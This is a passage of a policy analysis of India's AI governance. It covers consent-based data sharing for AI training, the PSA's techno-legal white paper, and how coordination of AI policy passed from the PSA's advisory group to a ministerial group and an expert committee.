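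Suppose a startup wants to train a diagnostic model on records from several hospitals. The exchange platform connects it with the hospitals, and they agree a machine-readable electronic contract that sets out the permitted uses. The startup then trains its model inside the secure environment and never receives the raw records. In October 2026, Sood described this as the model travelling to the data. The system also records the data's source, its permissions and how the developer used it, so that an auditor can check the training.

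Even if names were removed, someone could identify a patient by combining the remaining details with other information. Differential privacy limits this risk mathematically. A training procedure is differentially private, for a chosen number ε, if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the model reveals very little about whether a given patient was in the data. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise during training.

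Ravindran and colleagues admit two limits. First, the noise that privacy technology adds can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Second, DEPA has little control over what happens after training ends. A bank could train a credit model with every permission in order and still use it to turn down good applicants from one district. The guidelines therefore call for bias audits, transparency about how models reach decisions, and rules for sensitive sectors, in addition to DEPA.

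Consent also means something different in the training version, because the contracts are between institutions, whereas in the financial system the customer decides. Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) describes the benefit as letting institutions collaborate while they keep control of their data. A hospital can keep control of its records without giving patients control over how it uses them. Strong privacy protection makes this difference matter less, but a patient might still object to a commercial use that reveals nothing personal.

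Krishnan released a handbook for the system in Bengaluru on 30 October 2026. MeitY prepared it with the iSPIRT Foundation, a technology think tank. The handbook says a "data deadlock" keeps useful records inside hospitals, banks and public agencies, and estimates the potential gain at $500 billion in AI-driven value for India's GDP by 2030. That figure should carry little weight until the system has been through trials. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) calls it a draft and reports that pilots in finance and healthcare are still being planned.

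If the pilots succeed, DEPA could provide access to data that owners would never upload to AIKosh. Jain's December 2025 white paper also recommended leaving data where it is. But the guidelines described DEPA for AI Training a month before the white paper, so the handbook is not clear evidence that MeitY took Jain's advice.

### The adviser's white paper

The PSA's office released the white paper *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework* on 23 January 2026. Sood called for "embedding legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design" in a statement carried in IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* (2026). The paper divides an AI system's life into five stages, beginning with data collection and data protection, and attaches controls to each. In *Top 14 Insights*, the law firm AMLEGALS identifies four principles behind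 these controls: standardised automated checks, audit trails that make accountability measurable, low-cost compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology.

The office wants to use systems such as DEPA for consent and auditing. To find problems in finished models, companies would carry out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and publish transparency reports. The AISI would evaluate and test AI systems, and a national database would collect reports of safety failures and security breaches, according to New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). Lokmat Times adds that public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society groups could submit reports. The office would rely on voluntary commitments from industry and reward companies that lead the way.

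Some of these controls conflict. A summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026) mentions tensions between privacy and model performance, and between fairness and collecting as little data as possible. For example, an auditor checking whether a model treats castes differently may need information that a privacy rule required the developer to discard. The office asks developers to weigh the risks and document their choices, and does not propose one rule for every case.

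The office argues that India can govern AI through technical controls backed by existing laws, without a standalone AI law. Bansal (2026), in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*, explains the office's reasoning that governance has to operate inside AI systems. Existing law mostly acts after the harm. For example, a deepfake victim can use provisions on impersonation, obscenity or defamation only once the fake exists, while a control inside the system that makes the video could label or block it first.

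This is a good argument for technical controls but a weaker one against a new law, because a statute could require the controls, whereas a voluntary scheme leaves the least careful companies free to ignore them. DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports the office's view that the Information Technology Act and the data protection law were not designed for risks across an AI system's whole life. That could equally be a reason to write a new law that covers those risks. The government may be reconsidering its position. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, though Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was still delayed in December.

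MeitY's techno-legal policy predates the white paper, so the white paper cannot be its source. Vaishnaw said in January 2025 that the AISI would take a techno-legal approach. The guidelines defined the term that November, and Sood endorsed it in a preface. The guidelines already included the testing role for the AISI, the incident database, the voluntary commitments with incentives, and the judgement that India did not yet need a separate AI law.

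Earlier advice from the PSA's circle may still have played a part. Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT, sat on a sub-committee that the PSA's advisory group set up. MeitY published the sub-committee's draft report in January 2025, the month of Vaishnaw's announcement, and Sharma then joined the committee that wrote the final guidelines. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Charts Techno-Legal Path for Responsible AI Governance*, the PSA's office also held a roundtable on techno-legal regulation with iSPIRT and IIT Madras before the February 2026 summit, and Kavita Bhatia, a senior MeitY official, took part. Because the same people advised both sides, the idea could have reached the minister through the adviser's group, through iSPIRT directly or from within the ministry.

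The paper adds the arrangement of controls by stage, the four principles and a blunter account of where existing law falls short. The arrangement by stage could help the AISI most, because a list of risks and controls for each stage would show which ones the institute's 13 projects don't cover. Most of the rest of the paper restates what MeitY's committee had published two months earlier.

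## Who coordinates AI policy: from the PSA's advisory group to a group chaired by the minister

In 2023 the PSA chaired a government advisory group on AI regulation. A subcommittee linked to him later suggested that the PSA could lead a group to coordinate AI policy, and a committee appointed by MeitY then named him as that group's chair. By April 2026, however, he was one of ten members of a coordinating group chaired by the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw.

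### The adviser's group and its subcommittee

The advisory group's task was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework", according to IndiaAI. It included representatives of the relevant ministries. Mishra reported in *Artificial intelligence framework on the anvil, brainstorming begins* that academics, industry associations such as Nasscom, and think tanks such as iSPIRT also took part.

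Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, belonged to the group and chaired its subcommittee on governance guidelines. Debjani Ghosh and iSPIRT's Sharad Sharma were also on the subcommittee.

Accounts differ on who created the subcommittee. According to the committee history in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the PSA's group set it up. The *Advisory Activities* page of CeRAI, the IIT Madras centre that Ravindran leads, lists it under the PSA's office but names MeitY as the body that formed it, on 9 November 2023. MeitY probably issued the formal order, and the subcommittee then worked under the PSA's guidance. If so, the ministry was involved from the start.

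MeitY also published the subcommittee's report in the first full week of January 2025. The subcommittee's main complaint was that departments and regulators were dealing with AI harms separately. It proposed a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, or Governance Group, which would meet regularly and issue joint guidance. The group would also look at AI systems from private companies that had no dealings with any regulator, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*.

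The group would include officials, regulators and people from industry and universities, and the PSA could head it, according to a Hindustan Times report that SFIT Library (2025) reposted. MeitY would house a Technical Secretariat of ministry officials, outside recruits and consultants to do the daily work. The secretariat would run a database of AI incidents and negotiate voluntary commitments with companies. At first, only public bodies would have to report incidents.

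The subcommittee left the legal questions to another sub-group, which would work with MeitY on the Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the Information Technology Act. Rishikaa and Singh (2025) noted in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* that the bill had made no significant progress since meetings in March and May 2023.

MeitY first gave the public until 27 January to comment, then extended the deadline by a month. It received more than 2,500 submissions. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, welcomed the report. *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), by the Internet Governance Project, objected to the term AI itself. It preferred "advanced machine learning" and pointed out that machine learning applications had been in use for 30 years.

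Lawyers and academics outside the consultation examined the proposed institutions more closely. Rishikaa and Singh, writing for the law firm Saikrishna & Associates, complained that the subcommittee had given the coordination group and the secretariat separate roles without explaining how they would work together. They also expected regulators' responsibilities to overlap and noted that the subcommittee had not suggested an independent regulator.

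Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, supported the coordination group and wanted it to include sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India and the telecom regulator. She worried that under the voluntary commitments, companies could do the bare minimum and citizens would gain no enforceable rights against them. She also found at least three approaches to regulation in the report: broad principles, technical controls that carry out legal rules, and direct regulation of companies or their activities. The subcommittee had not explained how to combine them.

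### The ministry's committee and the November 2025 guidelines

In July 2025 MeitY formed a new committee to review the comments and write the final guidelines. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who ran IndiaAI, said at the launch that AI was continuing to evolve (MeitY, 2025). Ravindran chaired this committee too, and Sharma and Ghosh, who was by then at NITI Aayog, returned as members. Five of the 11 people listed worked for or advised MeitY or IndiaAI. None was listed as representing the PSA's office.

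Sood remained visibly involved. He wrote the preface to the guidelines and formally unveiled them on 5 November, with two senior officials from his office present. He summed up the framework as "Do No Harm", a phrase close to one of the subcommittee's January principles.

In the guidelines, the committee made MeitY the "nodal" (lead) ministry, responsible for AI adoption and regulation. It listed the PSA's office among the advisory bodies, alongside NITI Aayog and the AI Safety Institute. To coordinate policy across ministries, it proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group (AIGG), which it described as a "decision-making body". Sector regulators would still enforce the law in their own fields.

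The committee suggested that the PSA should chair the AIGG. The other members would come from:

- the IT, home and foreign ministries, and the departments of telecommunications and of science and technology;
- regulators, including those for telecoms, competition, data protection, banking and securities;
- NITI Aayog and the PSA's own office.

The committee called this list illustrative, so MeitY was free to change it. Under the proposal, the adviser would have led the discussion between departments, while MeitY kept responsibility for regulation.

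*India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report from the day of the launch, describes the guidelines as "a significantly changed revision" of the January framework. However, the guidelines kept much of the earlier institutional plan, including the coordinating group, the incident database and the voluntary commitments. The committee moved outside experts from the coordinating group to a separate Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), which MeitY would set up. The TPEC and the AI Safety Institute took over much of the advisory work that the subcommittee had planned for the Technical Secretariat.

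The principles changed more. In January the subcommittee had wanted harm mitigation to be the core principle of regulation, although it counted lost innovation as a kind of harm. The November committee replaced the subcommittee's eight principles with seven adapted from a Reserve Bank of India committee, on which Ravindran also sat. One of them, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The committee also dropped the idea of starting with compulsory incident reports from public bodies, and instead encouraged both public and private organisations to report incidents without fear of penalties.

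The PSA's office repeated the institutional plan in its January 2026 white paper, with the PSA chairing the AIGG and MeitY housing the TPEC. It argued that the group would address "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes", New Kerala reported. MeitY's committee had already included a PSA chair in the guidelines, adopting the idea from the PSA's own subcommittee.

### The minister takes the chair

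The ministry did not follow that advice. On 13 April 2026 it created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) through an office memorandum, an administrative order that Vaishnaw approved. Vaishnaw chairs the group, and Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, is vice-chair. MeitY's secretary, its most senior civil servant, is the convener.

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) lists seven other members: the PSA, the Chief Economic Adviser, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

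The table compares this arrangement with the two earlier proposals.

| | Subcommittee, January 2025 | Guidelines, November 2025 | MeitY's orders, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group | AIGG | AIGEG |
| Chair | Possibly the PSA | PSA | IT minister |
| Sector regulators | Included | Included | Left out |
| Members from outside government | Included | None suggested | None |
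| Expert support | Technical Secretariat in MeitY | TPEC, which MeitY would set up | TPEC under MeitY's secretary |

Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, called the absence of regulators from the group a "notable gap" that raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. Leaving them out keeps the group small, as the drafting committee had wanted. But the Reserve Bank would have to apply any common policy to banks, and the telecom regulator to phone companies, and neither is a member. MeitY could invite them to particular meetings, although its order doesn't provide for this.

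The home and foreign ministries are missing too. The foreign ministry's absence is odd because the guidelines had made that ministry responsible for India's AI diplomacy, and one of the AIGEG's tasks is to develop India's position on AI governance.

Six of the group's nine tasks come almost word for word from the AIGG proposal. They include coordinating policy across departments, overseeing national initiatives, and studying new risks and the need for legal amendments. The other three concern the economy:

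- write a roadmap, with industry and others, for deploying AI over the next decade, including which jobs it will affect and where;
- sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer";
- assess effects on the labour market in advance, and plan for workers' transitions.

The sorting depends on whether India has the data, skills and laws for a use, and on how well the labour market could adjust. A customer-service system that works well might still be put under "defer" because the workers it replaced would have few other jobs to go to.

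These additions probably came from the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy. Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* says the survey identified the need for an authority that could align AI deployment with "labour realities". That would also explain why the Chief Economic Adviser, whose office prepares the survey, has a seat that the guidelines did not suggest.

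MeitY's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) calls the group India's "central institutional mechanism" for AI governance policy. The order creating the group sets no voting rule, quorum or meeting timetable, and does not make its conclusions binding on other departments. The group can issue guidelines on how to hold companies accountable under existing law, but enforcement stays with the bodies that already have legal powers.

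No account of an AIGEG meeting or decision seems to have become public by early December 2026. The group may have met privately, as government committees often do, but without a published roadmap or list of deferred uses, the public cannot tell whether it has changed any department's plans.

### The expert committee

MeitY created the TPEC on the same day, and IANS's *MeitY forms tech policy panel to guide AI Governance Group* (2026) reported its formation on 18 April. The committee briefs the AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps and policy abroad. It also advises on India's AI diplomacy.

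According to MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), the ministry's secretary chairs the committee, and the PSA's office has no representative on it. The other members are Ravindran, IIT Gandhinagar director Rajat Moona, and representatives of the industry bodies Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the hardware association MAIT.

This committee has a narrower range of expertise than the drafting committee asked for, which included law and public policy, public administration and national security as well as engineering. The industry representatives may bring some legal knowledge, but three of this committee's six seats belong to associations whose members the AIGEG's policies would affect. No seat is reserved for consumer groups, labour organisations or civil society, even though three of the AIGEG's tasks concern jobs and deployment.

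The MeitY secretary both convenes the AIGEG and chairs the TPEC, the expert committee that advises it, so MeitY has a large say in the questions the group considers and the advice it receives. Ravindran provides some continuity with the PSA's original group, but he sits on the TPEC as a professor, not as the PSA's representative.

### Minister or adviser

MeitY gave no reason in its order for making the minister the chair. Nadkarni did not discuss the choice either, since her criticism was about the regulators. The PSA's office had argued for coordination under the PSA because a single group would reduce fragmentation, but a minister's group could do that as well. Any argument for one chair over the other therefore has to rest mostly on the powers and interests of the two offices.

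A minister can take a proposal to the Cabinet, defend it in Parliament and direct his own ministry to carry it out, while the PSA can only recommend. When an adviser last had the coordinating role, on VijayRaghavan's 2019 panel, he left no public record of settling anything. Even as minister, Vaishnaw cannot give orders to the secretaries for telecommunications or economic affairs, who answer to other ministers, so he would need their agreement or a Cabinet decision.

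The argument for having the adviser coordinate AI policy is that he is further removed from the ministry that promotes AI. MeitY is responsible for both encouraging AI adoption and regulating it, and its mission funds Indian models, in Sarvam AI's case in return for convertible debt. If the AIGEG had to decide whether to defer a use of AI that relied on one of those models, its chair would be the minister responsible for the investment.

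Sood would not have been a fully neutral chair either, since by his own account his office developed the mission. But he runs no AI ministry and has no comparable budget to defend. His difficulty would have been getting MeitY to accept a decision once it was made.

On balance, the minister is better placed to get decisions carried out, which matters a good deal because the group has no legal powers of its own. The conflict of interest would be easier to accept if someone outside MeitY chaired the expert committee. The PSA was an obvious candidate, and the ministry could have appointed him while keeping the chair of the main group.

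### The move towards a law

The first large test of this arrangement is deciding whether India should have an AI law. In November 2025 the drafting committee decided against a separate law "at this stage", based on its assessment of the risks, but its long-term action plan included new laws to deal with emerging risks and capabilities.

Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper on 8 October 2026. "I will request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper," he said, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He wanted it to focus on safety, and also mentioned deepfakes, skills and AI's effects on people. He expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, and said legislation alone could not govern AI. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026)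 described the planned paper as the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework.

He went further on 23 October, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). This reversed the guidelines' judgement, less than a year after their launch, that the risks did not warrant a law. It was still consistent with their reasoning, which had made the need for a law depend on the level of risk.

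His one-month deadline passed without a paper. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The explanation is believable, since a paper drafted in October could already have missed important risks. But any detailed rules will be hard to finish if the drafters have to start again with each new group of models.

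There is no public sign that the PSA's office has contributed to the paper. Vaishnaw gave the task to "the department", and as IT minister and AIGEG chair he could do so without a recommendation from the group. Sood may have commented in private. He sits on the AIGEG, whose tasks include studying the need for legal amendments, so he can formally raise objections if the group discusses the paper.

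An AI bill would go against the January 2026 white paper from the PSA's office but fit the office's earlier call for AI regulations. MeitY could reject the office's advice on whether to legislate and still use much of its advice on what the law should require.
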